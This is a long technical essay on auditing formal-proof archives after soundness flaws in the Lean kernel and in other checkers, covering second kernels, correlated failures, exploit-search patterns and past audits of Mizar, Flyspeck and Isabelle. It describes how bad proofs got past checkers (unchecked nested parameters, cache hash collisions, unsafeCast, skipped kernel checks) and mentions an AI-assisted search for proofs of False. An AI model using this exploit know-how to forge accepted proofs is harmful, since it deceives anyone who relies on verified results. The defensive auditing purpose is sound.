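The auditor gives the second kernel the same export file that the repaired official kernel checked. If the second kernel fails on it, the auditor first establishes whether the kernel rejected the proof or stopped without finishing the check.

The Arena's own results show how easily rejections get mixed up with other failures. Its entry for nanoda counts both as rejections. In June, sonanoda scored 49 out of 49 on the invalid proofs then in the collection. One of these was a proof of False that sonanoda never read, because its error message reported a missing field in the first line of the file. An auditor who tests a checker on known bad proofs should therefore read the error messages and also try a valid proof in the same file format.

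Deep proofs can exhaust a checker's stack, the memory that keeps track of nested function calls. Nanoda hard-codes a stack of 16 MiB per thread. The Arena's maintainers raise this to 256 MiB because some of their tests need it, so an auditor's unmodified copy of Nanoda could fail on valid proofs.

Lean4lean is awkward for old archives because it checks that Lean's most basic definitions have the form it expects. Lean Kernel Arena warns that this makes it sensitive to the Lean version. Lean4lean could also raise false alarms in an audit, since it wrongly rejects seven of the Arena's 150 valid tests, including an export of a project on the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations.

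If the second kernel rejected the proof itself, the next step is to reduce the export file to the rejected declaration and its dependencies, then check that file with a third kernel. Agreement between two kernels does not settle whether the proof is valid, since both may have the same bug, but the smaller file makes it easier to find the rule that the kernels implement differently.

Kernels can disagree because nobody has settled the rule, and such a disagreement is not evidence of a soundness bug in any of them. The Arena has 30 tests with no required verdict, including one for the irregular parameter that came up in the discussion of the Collatz repair. Of the 36 entries, 17 accept that file, 17 reject it and two decline it. Nanoda and lean4lean accept it, while the official kernel, kiota and lean-inductive-models reject it.

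### Which kernels accepted the bad proofs

The table covers five flaws that Lean's developers fixed in July and August 2026. The verdicts date from when each flaw was still present. "Exposed" means that the kernel had the flaw, but no verdict on a specific bad proof is recorded.

| Flaw | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean | lean-inductive-models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked nested parameters (#14576) | accepted | accepted until about 21 July, then rejected | lacked the same check | unknown |
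| The `is_prop` test (#14807) | accepted | accepted | believed unaffected | unknown |
| Cached equality test (#14806) | accepted | rejected | unknown | rejected |
| Reference-count overflow (#14838) | exposed | unaffected | unknown | unknown |
| Old GMP arithmetic (#14833) | exposed | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Most verdicts in the lower four rows come from the Lean Language Reference. Current versions of all four kernels reject the Arena's tests for nested parameters, `is_prop` and cached equality. These results can't fill in the unknown cells, because a kernel's author may have added the missing check after the flaw became public.

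The official kernel does badly in every row because the table lists flaws that people found by attacking that kernel. A table of nanoda's flaws would look different. The Arena's notes describe two proofs of False that nanoda accepted until its maintainers fixed it, and do not report that the official kernel accepted either.

One bug made nanoda lose track of a "+1" when comparing two universe levels, so it accepted that a level could be at least as large as itself plus one. The other involved recursors, the functions that Lean generates for defining things by recursion on a data type. An export file includes each recursor's computation rules, and a checker should derive the rules itself and compare them with those in the file. Nanoda compared the file's rules with themselves, so any rule passed.

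### How kernels come to share a flaw

The check on nested parameters was missing from lean4lean because it was missing from the code copied into it. Forks inherit flaws in the same way. If nanobruijn's author copied nanoda before a flaw was repaired, nanobruijn keeps the flaw until someone repairs it there too.

Two kernels with separate code can still run on the same supporting software. The reference-count flaw was in Lean's runtime, so it did not affect nanoda, which is written in Rust. Lean4lean and lean-inductive-models are Lean programs that use that runtime. Nobody has published a test of whether the overflow could make them give wrong results, but there is no obvious reason why it couldn't. Old versions of GMP pose a similar problem. According to the Lean Language Reference, kernels that don't depend on GMP should catch its errors. But compiled Lean programs ordinarily use GMP for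 large numbers, so adding lean4lean to an audit offers little protection against an arithmetic fault in GMP.

The `is_prop` flaw is harder to explain. The official kernel and nanoda both had it, while the developers believe that lean4lean did not. Ancestry alone would suggest the opposite. The flaw arose when a kernel could not simplify a type far enough to determine whether it was a proposition. A programmer who considers only "proposition" and "not a proposition" will probably treat this undetermined case as "not a proposition", which is unsafe. Two people could easily make that mistake independently, particularly if the description they worked from omitted the case.

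The exploits of the cached equality test show that a kernel's rejection of a file may depend on details of that file. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* builds three functions for which the official kernel's old cache supplied an equality that a direct comparison would not find. Using that equality, the kernel generated a recursor whose computation rule left out the induction hypothesis. The cache worked only on terms with the same hash code, so the file needed terms whose hash codes matched in the official kernel. A kernel that computes hash codes differently might reject this file and still have a similar flaw. Nanoda rejected both known exploits, which is good evidence that those two files are invalid but weaker evidence that nanoda has no such flaw.

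After this flaw, the developers added a second check inside the official kernel (#14808). The kernel now type-checks each recursor it generates and tests whether every computation rule returns a value of the right type. This should catch a rule that is missing its induction hypothesis. But the new check relies on the kernel's usual equality test, so a second kernel is a better check if that test is faulty.

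### How much a second kernel adds

The classic evidence on shared mistakes comes from John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on over a thousand inputs, far more often than if their failures had been independent. Some of the students made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

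The experiment shows that separate authorship alone doesn't justify multiplying the programs' failure rates. Its numbers don't carry over to proof checkers, because it used students and one small problem. A second version may still help, since most failures of one program were not shared by all the others.

Suppose that each of two kernels misses a bad proof with probability p, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

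$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With p = 0.05 and no correlation, the probability that both kernels miss a bad proof is 0.0025, or 25 in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.3, it rises to 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or about 0.017 (roughly 168 in 10,000). The second kernel still catches about two-thirds of the bad proofs the first one misses, compared with 95% if their errors were independent.

The Arena's results give a rough idea of how often real kernels make the same mistakes. Of the 97 invalid proofs, lazylean, a C++ program, accepts three, and nanoclo, a Rust program, accepts two. An auditor who assumed their mistakes were independent would expect about 0.06 shared mistakes (3 × 2 / 97). But lazylean accepts both of the proofs that nanoclo accepts, which gives a correlation of about 0.8. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the two shared tests are variants of the same trick and the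 Arena's maintainers did not pick their tests at random. The kernels may also have some common ancestry that the Arena does not record.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to an author who can run both kernels. If the author keeps altering a flawed proof until both accept it, both will almost certainly miss the flaw. De Moura described the Collatz proof as built to fit both checkers. Against an author like this, it helps to use a kernel the author probably didn't test against, or a version released after the proof.

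### A search for flaws across several kernels

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to search several proof checkers for proofs of False. The search found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. The two in nanoda may be those in the Arena's notes, which date from around the same time.

These numbers are not a reliable ranking because, as Stérin himself cautioned, the searches did not receive equal hints from experts. An expert who knows where a kernel is weak can greatly reduce how much a model has to search, so the counts partly reflect how much help each search received.

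The search found no proofs of False that worked in Lean's official kernel, but it missed the flaw in nested parameters, which was already there in March. Within five months, people working with AI models had found several more flaws in the same kernel. The search does support checking with more than one kernel, since it found proofs of False that worked in nanoda.

### Translation and verified checkers

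Lean-inductive-models is meant to reduce shared mistakes by handling data types differently. The official kernel has code that decides directly whether a data type's definition is acceptable and what its recursor computes. Most of the flaws in the table concern that code or were exploited through it. Breitner's checker instead translates data types into a simpler logic, where it must build them from more basic ones. In theory, a small fixed set of data types is enough to build the others. If a declaration has a recursor whose type and computation rule disagree, the construction should fail, because nothing in the simpler logic behaves that way. Both exploits of the cached equality test failed there.

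A successful translation is evidence about one file and does not prove that the translator will handle every future file correctly. A mistake in the translator could still let an invalid proof through, but it would probably differ from the official kernel's mistake, which is what an auditor wants from a second checker.

Lean4lean is not yet a verified checker, meaning one with a mathematical proof that it accepts only what the logic allows. Its first paper describes progress on formalising Lean's rules and on proving properties of the checker. In a 2025 summary, Carneiro writes that Lean's logic has been proved sound on paper, using a set-theoretic interpretation, but that nobody has formalised the proof. His written rules are also still incomplete for inductive types, so no theorem based on them could yet fully cover the code where the Collatz flaw was. For now, an auditor should treat lean4lean's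 verdict as that of an ordinary tested program.

Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a verified counterpart of HOL Light, in 2022. They proved that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic. Their proof covers the machine code that runs, whereas a proof about the source code alone would not rule out errors introduced by a compiler bug.

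Abrahamsson and his colleagues checked the theorem in HOL4, another prover in the LCF tradition, so a reader has to trust HOL4 for that one proof. The theorem also assumes that the processor behaves as their model of it does and that the underlying set theory is consistent. It guarantees only that accepted theorems are valid, so Candle could still fail on a good HOL Light script that uses a feature Candle doesn't support. An auditor could re-run archived HOL Light sources in Candle, but Candle can't read Lean or Rocq proofs, which use different logics.

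### The argument for smaller kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, that proof assistants should put less in their kernels. In Isabelle, for example, when a user declares a list or a tree, code outside the kernel constructs the type from simpler things and proves that it has the expected properties. The kernel checks each step of that proof, so if the outside code has a bug, the proof fails and the user gets an error message. In Lean, the kernel generates the recursor and its rules itself, so a bug there can allow a proof of False.

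The 2026 flaws fit this argument rather well. The nested-parameter flaw was in code that Isabelle's kernel would not have had, and the cached equality exploits made the kernel generate a bad recursor.

The usual reply is that Lean's logic needs its kernel to compute with data types. In Lean, 2 + 2 and 4 are equal by computation, and a proof can rely on this without mentioning it. If the kernel had no rules for recursion on natural numbers, the proof would have to spell out each step as a separate equation, and proofs with a lot of calculation would become extremely long.

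The reply is stronger for everyday use than for an audit, because users need quick answers as they work but an auditor can leave a slower checker running overnight. lean-inductive-models takes 36.0 minutes of processor time for Mathlib, only about 7% more than the official kernel. So Lean can keep its large kernel for daily work while auditors recheck the data types by construction.

A smaller kernel would not have prevented every bug in the table. The reference-count overflow was in the runtime and the arithmetic errors were in GMP, and even a very small kernel depends on code outside itself. To guard against such faults, the second checker has to use a different runtime and a different arithmetic library.

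## Searching for known exploit patterns

A search for exploit patterns looks only for the feature that one known flaw requires, so a match points to a particular flaw. A rejection by the repaired kernel doesn't show by itself which flaw a declaration used. Some searches also work on source that no longer builds, while replaying an old project may fail before the kernel checks the declaration. But a search finds only uses of flaws that someone has described, and it is easy to describe a flaw wrongly.

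### From a fix to a pattern

Most kernel fixes add a check that enforces some condition. Only declarations that violate that condition can have exploited the flaw, so those are exactly the ones to search for.

Testing for the exact pattern may be slow or need a working type checker, so an auditor can start with a looser condition. Any looser condition works if every declaration that matches the exact pattern also meets it. The first pass then lists too many declarations but doesn't miss any that match the exact pattern.

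Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 and the Lean Language Reference's release notes for 4.33.1 describe most kernel fixes in a sentence or two, which is often enough to write a search pattern.

| Fix | Exact pattern | Faster first pass |
|---|---|---|
| #14577 | an ill-typed argument in a nested occurrence | any nested data type |
| #14498 | a free variable in the value of an opaque declaration | any opaque declaration |
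| #14616 | a declaration name containing `_nested` | none needed, since a text search is enough |
| #14582 | a data type that refers to itself with changed parameters or universe levels | any recursive data type that has parameters or universe levels |
| #14806 | none in the term itself | none |

The last row is empty because the fix to the equality test replaced a data structure and added no condition to negate.

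A first pass that looks broad enough can also miss exploits. For the `is_prop` flaw, a search for any term that extracts a field could miss exploits of the copy that #14843 repaired, because they need not extract a field.

Official records can help with the wording but need checking against each other. For the free-variable flaw, OSV's *CVE-2026-72711* explains more precisely than the release note that the kernel found the variable's type in a cache before it reached the test for whether the variable was in scope. But OSV gives 4.32.2 as the repaired version, while the Lean Language Reference announces the fix in 4.32.1.

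### The nested-parameter flaw, step by step

The kernel failed to check some arguments inside nested data types, so it accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that the kernel converts a nested declaration only temporarily. The stored declaration therefore still contains the original arguments, and a search can read them.

In the pseudocode below, a nested occurrence is a use of an existing data type with the type being defined as one of its parameters, such as `List Tree` inside the definition of `Tree`.

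```
for each data type declaration D in the archive:
    for each nested occurrence N in a constructor field of D:
        list D                                      (first pass)
        if some argument of N vanishes from the auxiliary type:
            keep D                                  (second pass)
            if N does not type-check:
                flag D                              (exact pattern)
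```

The first pass needs no type checking and should discard most of a mathematics library, because such a library declares far more theorems than data types. The second pass keeps only declarations with an argument that the old kernel could have missed.

Here is the search on five invented declarations. `Box`, the earlier example, has a contents type and a colour that no field stores. `Chain` is a list whose type also includes a colour. A non-empty chain holds an item and a shorter chain of the same colour.

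| Declaration | Contains | First pass | Second pass | Exact pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Point` | two numbers | dropped | | |
| `Tree1` | `List Tree1` | listed | dropped | |
| `Tree2` | `Box Tree2 red` | listed | kept | no match, because `red` is a colour |
| `Tree3` | `Box Tree3 7` | listed | kept | flagged |
| `Tree4` | `Chain Tree4 7` | listed | kept | flagged |

`Tree4` shows why the second pass checks whether an argument disappears. The kernel replaces `Chain Tree4 7` with the auxiliary type everywhere, including in the field for the shorter chain, so the colour, 7, disappears. The postmortem quoted by skybrian describes the dangerous parameters as those "not mentioned in constructor fields". Taken literally, that would exclude the colour, because it appears in the type of that field. I deduced the disappearance from the kernel's procedure, and I know of no published test of it.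 This suggests leaving out the second pass unless type-checking every nested occurrence would take too long.

The last step is only as reliable as the type checker that performs it. The mid-July 2026 version of nanoda accepted the hidden argument in the Collatz proof, so a search using that version would have reported nothing.

A later fix, #14582, widened the pattern to include well-typed arguments in which the type being defined appears with the wrong parameters. An auditor who adds this second pattern should record its hits separately, since some may be harmless. No known proof of False uses the irregular example in the Lean Kernel Arena, and an older check already rejected the variant in which the outer type stores a value.

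The search for ill-typed arguments is a proposal. I found no published run of it over an archive, so I have no figures for how many declarations would remain after each pass.

### What a wrong description costs

By early August 2026 there were two accounts of this flaw, and they lead to different searches. According to Lean's release notes, the cause was the unchecked arguments. According to the advisory that Brossard posted on 2 August, the cause was unverified projections, and a hash collision helped the bad term get through.

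An auditor working from the advisory would look for a projection that names one structure but reads from another, and perhaps also for two different terms that share a hash code. That search should find the published proof, which has both features. It would miss `Tree3` and `Tree4`, which have neither. Those two are probably harmless, but the search would also miss an exploit built on some other ill-typed term.

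There is some reason to expect exploits without a bad projection. The Collatz proof used a bad projection that the old version of nanoda would also accept, but someone who wanted to fool only the official kernel could have picked another term. The published examples all use a projection, so nobody knows how many other terms would work.

Hash collisions are also a poor search criterion because many occur by chance. Assuming 32-bit hash codes and 100 million distinct terms, chance alone would produce about 1.2 million colliding pairs (100 million squared, divided by 2 and then by 2³²). The exploit's author also matched the terms' approximate depths. Requiring that match would reduce the number, but the auditor would still have a long list of harmless terms to read.

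The official vulnerability record corrected only part of this. *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*, which NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, published on 20 August, adds the unchecked arguments but still puts projections first. It does call the hash collision "the technique used to reach the flaw, not its cause".

The advisory's account may be partly right. Lean 4.33.0 includes #14631, which makes the kernel compare structure names when it compares two projections. But Lean describes that change as hardening, and the fix for the Collatz flaw is #14577. Reading the fix is the quickest way to settle such a disagreement. If the changed code doesn't test for the feature in the description, that feature is probably specific to one exploit rather than part of the flaw.

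The advisory also recommended re-checking old proofs with the patched kernel. This works whichever account is right, because the kernel applies the new check without anyone having to describe it.

### Source text

A text search takes seconds and works on projects that no longer build. Brossard's advisory supplies a useful list of search terms by naming things his proof of 0 = 1 did not use:

- `sorry`
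- `unsafeCast`, which makes Lean treat a value as having another type
- `debug.skipKernelTC`, which switches off kernel checking
- `addDeclWithoutChecking`
- calls to code in other languages

Each pattern indicates a different way of getting a bad proof accepted. A search for `unsafeCast` would have flagged the forged number that got past SafeVerify in January.

The auditor would have to search for `addDecl` to catch the Collatz exploit, but legitimate metaprograms use it too. For example, Mathlib's `@[simps]` attribute generates lemmas and has to register them. Most hits will be false alarms in a library with a lot of automation, so this search is more useful on a project that is presented as plain mathematics and has no obvious need for metaprograms.

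Text searches miss calls in imported packages unless the auditor searches those too. They can also miss disguised calls, because Lean lets users define new syntax and even replace the parser, so a line beginning with `theorem` may not do what it appears to do. The code that makes such a change must be in the project or its imports and tends to look unusual, so an auditor can search for it as well. Searching for suspicious calls doesn't help with a flaw that ordinary source can trigger, such as Rocq's CVE-2026-72703, which requires only a recursive function of a certain shape.

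### Proof terms and stored proofs of False

Searching the terms avoids the problem of disguised source, because the kernel received the same terms however the author produced them. Export files are the safest place to look, but structural patterns need more than a text search. In the Lean Kernel Arena's discussion thread, James Hanson pointed out that each piece of an expression has its own entry in the file and entries refer to each other by number. His export of one short lemma about addition ran to 572 lines. The search program has to rebuild the terms before it can look for a nested occurrence.

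Some exploits leave no trace in an exported term. The reference-count flaw was in how the program runs rather than in any one term, and a search for a forged number has to read the compiled file. Looser search passes raise false alarms on legitimate uses of a feature, but a declaration with an ill-typed argument breaks the typing rules even if its author meant no harm.

The simplest term search looks for any theorem whose statement is False. It has almost no false alarms, since a consistent archive contains no such theorem except in a file that demonstrates a flaw. But it misses an exploit that derives the contradiction inside the proof of an ordinary-looking theorem and saves only that theorem. The stored statement can also be a disguised falsehood, such as 0 = 1 or a new name defined to mean False. The flaw in OSV's record produced an opaque constant of type False, which a search limited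 to theorems would also miss.

An auditor can extend the search to every part of every proof, looking for steps that reach False with no assumptions. Such a step cannot occur in a valid proof. Proofs by contradiction also reach False, but those steps depend on a temporary assumption. The search would catch an exploit that hides its contradiction inside another theorem, though an author could evade it by making the step depend on an irrelevant variable. An exploit that makes the kernel confuse two types may not need False, because it can present an unrelated value directly as a proof of the target theorem.

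### A kernel that logs

An auditor could alter a repaired kernel so that its new checks log failures instead of rejecting declarations. This would avoid the need for a separate search program. For the nested-parameter flaw, the log entry would give the declaration's name and the argument that failed the check.

Unlike an ordinary replay, the logging kernel would record `odd_sq` and continue, without also failing the theorems that cite it. If each recent check had its own label in the log, one run would also show which fix each declaration fails, so the auditor wouldn't need to try kernels from before and after each repair. The auditor also wouldn't risk writing an incorrect search pattern, because the log uses the developers' own code.

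The fix for the equality test adds no new check, so the altered kernel could keep the old grouping of equal terms and also run the direct comparison. It would log each case where only the grouping made two terms equal. Some of those cases would come from valid proofs, since equality is supposed to be transitive, so this log would need more sorting than the others.

After the first entry, the kernel's environment contains a declaration that breaks the rules. The kernel may then crash, run forever or log errors that only follow from the first one, so the auditor should not treat the rest of the run as a check. The log will also be incomplete if the repair is incomplete. For example, a kernel with #14807 but not #14843 would have logged nothing for an exploit of the second copy.

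The log would also miss faults outside the kernel. It would have been empty for Trail of Bits' nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the kernel correctly checked the terms it received.

I found no published trial of a logging kernel on an archive of proofs. Adding logging to a check like #14577 looks like a small code change, but nobody has reported how many log entries a large library would produce.

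### Printing a declaration and elaborating it again

A Lean metaprogrammer, writing in 2026 about a bet on flawed AI-generated proofs, suggested testing stored declarations with the elaborator. The auditor prints a declaration as ordinary source code and elaborates it. For the malformed data type in the Collatz proof, this gives an error before anything reaches the kernel. He proposed running this test automatically on every declaration in a suspicious proof and inspecting the ones that fail.

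Printing the declarations and elaborating the output can expose a bad term even if nobody knows about the flaw beforehand, because the elaborator may reject a term that a metaprogram originally slipped past it. The auditor can load the declarations from an export file into a fresh copy of Lean, so that none of the author's code can interfere with the printing.

False alarms are likely to be the main difficulty. Lean prints terms for people to read, and by default it hides details that the elaborator may be unable to recover. Printing every detail helps, but a valid term can still fail to elaborate when read back in, particularly if a tactic generated it in a form that no person would write. The elaborator may also fill in a missing detail differently and produce a valid term other than the archived one, so the test passes without checking the original.

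The test also misses any flaw that the elaborator shares or that ordinary source code can trigger. A forged number would print as normal digits and pass the test.

So far the only evidence is one malformed data type, which fails as expected. No one has published a trial on a whole archive or measured the rate of false alarms. For the nested-parameter flaw, an auditor could keep the work manageable by testing only nested data types.

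### The Arena's must-reject tests

An auditor needs files known to be bad to test whether a search works. In March 2025 these were hard to find. In *Negative lean kernel tests* (Hill and Bailey, 2025), Aaron Hill asked whether there were any invalid export files that people writing their own checkers could use, and Chris Bailey offered a few from the tests for his Rust checker. The Arena, which started in January 2026, now provides a public collection of such files.

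On 28 November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena had 97 tests that a checker must reject. Anyone can download them, together with 140 valid files, as an archive of 8.4 MB. A count of the tests listed on the Lean Kernel Arena's page for the checker kiota gives this breakdown:

| Group | Must-reject tests |
|---|---|
| main collection | 37 |
| smaller collection | 5 |
| performance | 8 |
| tutorial | 47 |

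Not all of the 97 tests correspond to past flaws. The tutorial tests cover basic mistakes, such as declaring the same name twice, so that people writing a new kernel can test one rule at a time. One early test declares a theorem whose statement isn't a proposition. Breitner said that "you cannot prove false with it", but he kept the test because the official kernel enforces the rule. The main collection has more of the historical material, including the Collatz flaw and `constlevels`, which Lean Kernel Arena's *always-decline* describes as a regression test for undefined behaviour in the official kernel.

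The collection covers only what an export file can contain. Breitner chose that limit to keep the question of whether a file contains a valid proof separate from everything else that can go wrong. Test files for flaws in the compiler, compiled files or axiom reports have to come from elsewhere.

Writing a search pattern from each test's description is better than comparing the archive with the test files, because a direct comparison would find only copies of known exploits. The pattern can be checked by running the search on the bad file and the valid ones. The search is broken if it misses the bad file, and it will probably raise too many false alarms on the archive if it flags many of the valid files.

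But passing such a test doesn't show that the pattern is right. Lean Kernel Arena's file for the nested-parameter flaw, `nested-unused-param`, contains the mismatched projection and the hash collision from the original exploit, so a search based on the advisory's account would flag it, as would a search for ill-typed arguments. To tell the two searches apart, the auditor has to make a second test file with a different ill-typed argument in the same place. `Box Tree3 7` would do, and it is safe to share because it doesn't prove anything.

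## What audits of human-written libraries found

Few people have re-checked a whole library of human-written proofs and published the result. The best-documented case is Mizar, where a second checker revealed that dozens of articles depended on a flaw in the first.

### The Mizar library

The library for Mizar, a proof language Andrzej Trybulec designed in 1973, now has 1,434 articles with more than 65,000 theorems. For decades only one program, the verifier, could check them all. *Reimplementing Mizar in Rust* (Carneiro, 2023) describes a second program, which Carneiro wrote by working through the original Pascal code and rewriting it in Rust. It checks the entire library in 11.8 minutes on eight processor cores.

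Mizar has no small kernel and no written specification. A valid Mizar proof is whatever the verifier accepts, so Carneiro had to follow the verifier's methods closely, and he warns that this limits the bugs he could find. An earlier project by Josef Urban sent individual steps of Mizar proofs to unrelated automatic provers. Those provers were more independent, but they could not confirm every step, and the project did not check how the steps fitted together.

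While rewriting the code, Carneiro found four soundness bugs and built a proof of False from each.

| Where the flaw was | What the verifier failed to do |
|---|---|
| Algebra with powers | notice when an exponent became too large for 32 bits, so it treated x to the power 2³² + 2 as x² |
| Applying a general theorem to a particular property | keep the "not" when the property was a negation |
| Writing out "P(1) and … and P(n)" in full | keep every part of P when P contained an "or" |
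| Comparing two statements of that form | compare anything except the first and last terms |

The last of these was the most serious because the method itself was wrong. For example, the statement "1+1 ≠ 3 and … and 2+2 ≠ 3" could mean that i ≠ 3 for every i from 2 to 4, which is false, or that i+i ≠ 3 for every i from 1 to 2, which is true. The first and last terms are the same in both readings, so the verifier accepted a proof of one as a proof of the other. Carneiro copied this method into his own program without noticing the flaw, which remained in both programs until he found it.

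Repairing that flaw broke proofs in the library, and the maintainers had to fix them, though Carneiro doesn't say how many. He writes in his abstract that nobody was exploiting the four flaws in the library, which is hard to reconcile with the broken proofs. Perhaps the repaired comparison wrongly rejected some legitimate steps, but an outsider can't tell without seeing the proofs.

The clearest dependence was on a fifth flaw, which Carneiro does not believe anyone could use to prove something false. A Mizar article begins with a list of what it imports, including built-in rules for basic notions such as the empty set. The verifier sometimes used the rule for emptiness without checking that the article had imported it, and a second mistake of the same kind cancelled the first. Carneiro repaired the 46 articles that depended on this flaw, about 3% of the library, by adding the missing import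 to each.

The flaw was so widespread because Mizar authors routinely tidy their work by deleting any import that the verifier doesn't seem to need. If the verifier wrongly accepts an article without a certain import, the author will sooner or later delete that import without knowing that the flaw exists.

### The Flyspeck proof

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, but after five years its referees said they were only "99% certain" of it. He then led the Flyspeck project, which finished a formal proof in 2014 after about 20 person-years of work, most of it in HOL Light.

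In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Adams partially audited Flyspeck, though not in response to a particular bug fix. He was concerned that HOL Light relies on its programming language, OCaml, to stop proof scripts from forging theorems, and that OCaml's protections had known gaps. Hales had paid outside contributors a bounty for each of some 700 lemmas, and about ten people had work accepted. A contributor could have exploited one of those gaps deliberately or triggered one through clumsy programming.

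Adams audited the part of Flyspeck that formalises the main mathematical text. This part has about 450,000 lines of script and takes 1.3 billion basic inference steps. He first ran the scripts as usual, which took about 3.5 hours. He then ran them in a modified HOL Light that recorded every inference, so that he could replay the proofs elsewhere without running the contributors' code. The replay took about six hours in HOL Zero, a small prover designed for checking other systems' proofs, and just over half an hour in a separate HOL Light system.

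Nothing failed. The main text had added no axioms, and both systems arrived at the same final theorem as the original.

That theorem, however, proves the Kepler conjecture only on the assumption that three sets of computed results are correct, and Adams did not port those computations. The largest set has about 23,000 inequalities and takes around 5,000 hours to check. His audit therefore covered most of the human-written proof but very little of the computation. He had also worked on Flyspeck, and HOL Zero comes from his own company. He acknowledges that his audit was not independent.

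Adams showed that his method could catch a forgery. He made one Flyspeck lemma false by changing a square to a fourth power, then got HOL Light to accept it by using a function from the project's own setup files. He printed the altered script in his paper as a puzzle for readers. The recording version of HOL Light would not have built the altered script. Reading the scripts would probably not have worked as well, because the function's name appears more than 30 other times in Flyspeck, always for something harmless.

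### Circular definitions in Isabelle

Isabelle lets users define one symbol differently for different types, so that + can mean one thing for whole numbers and another for polynomials. The system must then make sure that the definitions aren't circular. Obua found that the 2005 release did not check this properly and accepted definitions that made a statement equal to its own negation.

Later releases had a proper check, but it followed dependencies only between constants, not through types. Kunčar and Popescu (2019), in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, describe a circular definition that passed this check. The user declares a truth value c without defining it, then defines a type whose elements are "true" and c, and finally defines c to mean "this type has more than one element". If c is true, the type has only one element, so c is false. If c is false, the type has two elements,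 so c is true.

Kunčar and Popescu found two separate flaws in 2014, and the dates of the repairs are easy to confuse. Adams reports that Isabelle2014 corrected a flaw Kunčar had found in the treatment of overloading. But every version before Isabelle2016 still accepted the circular definition that passes through a type, so Adams presumably means the other flaw. An auditor who assumed Isabelle2014 fixed both would miss two years of proofs exposed to the circular definition.

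Before the official repair, the researchers published a patch for Isabelle2014 on a web page also titled *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*. The patch makes each definition depend on every constant and type it names. With the patch applied, Isabelle rejects the published proof of False. The researchers also re-checked the whole Isabelle distribution and the Archive of Formal Proofs by building them with the patch.

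But they did this to measure speed. The page reports that the patch had no observable effect on build times and doesn't mention whether any entry failed. If many had failed, the timings would hardly have been comparable, so the archive probably contained few or no circular definitions. Later versions of the archive also had to build with Isabelle2016, which includes the correction, but an author could have made an entry build again by rewriting a circular definition without reporting it.

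Unlike Mizar, Isabelle now has a precise account of what its definitions may do. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) presents a machine-checked proof that the logic is consistent with overloaded definitions. The paper confirms Kunčar and Popescu's argument and corrects it in a few places. The proof gives auditors a standard for archived entries, but someone still has to check each entry against it.

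Paulson didn't accept that this was a soundness bug. In *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics* (2018), a mailing-list discussion, he wrote that only "a sufficiently devious" user could sneak in such a definition, and that users should take responsibility for their definitions. That is reasonable if one person writes all the definitions. But Isabelle lets users define a symbol for a new type long after someone else declared it, so definitions by several people could form a circle even if none of them had written anything circular. A theorem that relied on such a circle would have no valid proof, whether or not the flaw is called a soundness bug.

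### Mathlib after the summer of 2026

The Lean developers did not announce a re-check of Mathlib after the July flaw. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, lists new tests, further kernel repairs and support for other checkers, but no re-check of existing libraries. The Lean Language Reference's notes for the repaired release don't mention one either.

The Lean Kernel Arena has in effect audited Mathlib, although it runs the library to test the kernels. In November 2026 the official entries were version 4.35.0 and a nightly build from 14 November, both released after all the July and August repairs. The Arena's results show that both accepted its export of Mathlib, as did Nanoda, lean4lean, lean-inductive-models and several other kernels. A few entries declined the file or ran out of time.

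So no theorem in that export depended on any of the flaws that the developers repaired in the summer. The stricter rule on data-type parameters and the new equality test could have caused false alarms by rejecting valid proofs, but neither did in this export.

The result covers only one revision of Mathlib. It excludes proofs that contributors had already deleted or rewritten, and it also excludes the thousands of projects outside Mathlib.

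A clean result was likely anyway, given how Mathlib accepts contributions. Rute (2025) asked about its safeguards in *What are all the checks in Mathlib*, and the answers described a heavy reliance on human review. Mathlib ran lean4checker, but it had no automatic check for extra axioms and relied on Lean's own warnings to catch `sorry`. Yury Kudryashov, who answered most of the questions, said that reviewers would reject any contribution that declared an axiom and that they also reviewed metaprograms. He thought this worked well as long as nobody was deliberately trying to fool them.

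Of these safeguards, only the review of metaprograms could have helped against the July flaw. But nanoda, an independent kernel, had also checked Mathlib before anyone knew about the flaw. In January 2026 James Hanson asked Chris B why nanoda checked Mathlib almost twice as fast as the official kernel. An ill-typed argument in Mathlib would have had to get past nanoda's own check too, which is very unlikely to happen by accident.

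### Where nobody has re-checked

Kunčar and Popescu mention a flaw in Coq that neither its developers nor its users noticed for 17 years. Until version 8.5, an error in the termination check made Coq inconsistent with propositional extensionality, the principle that equivalent propositions are equal.

Coq does not assume this principle, so an author has to add it as an axiom. An auditor can therefore use axiom reports to narrow the search to proofs that assume the principle or something that implies it. Proofs could have depended on the flaw during the 17 years it went unnoticed, because nobody knew to look for them.

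*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives a better argument for not worrying. CompCert is a C compiler with a Coq proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program should. Monniaux and Boulmé consider what could make that proof worthless, including a bug in Coq, which has had about one critical bug a year.

Monniaux and Boulmé assume that CompCert's designers were honest. A Coq bug would then do harm only if a designer triggered it by mistake, the faulty proof looked innocent enough to survive inspection, and the bug let through a wrong optimisation that misbehaves too rarely for testing to reveal it. They write that this combination "seems highly unlikely".

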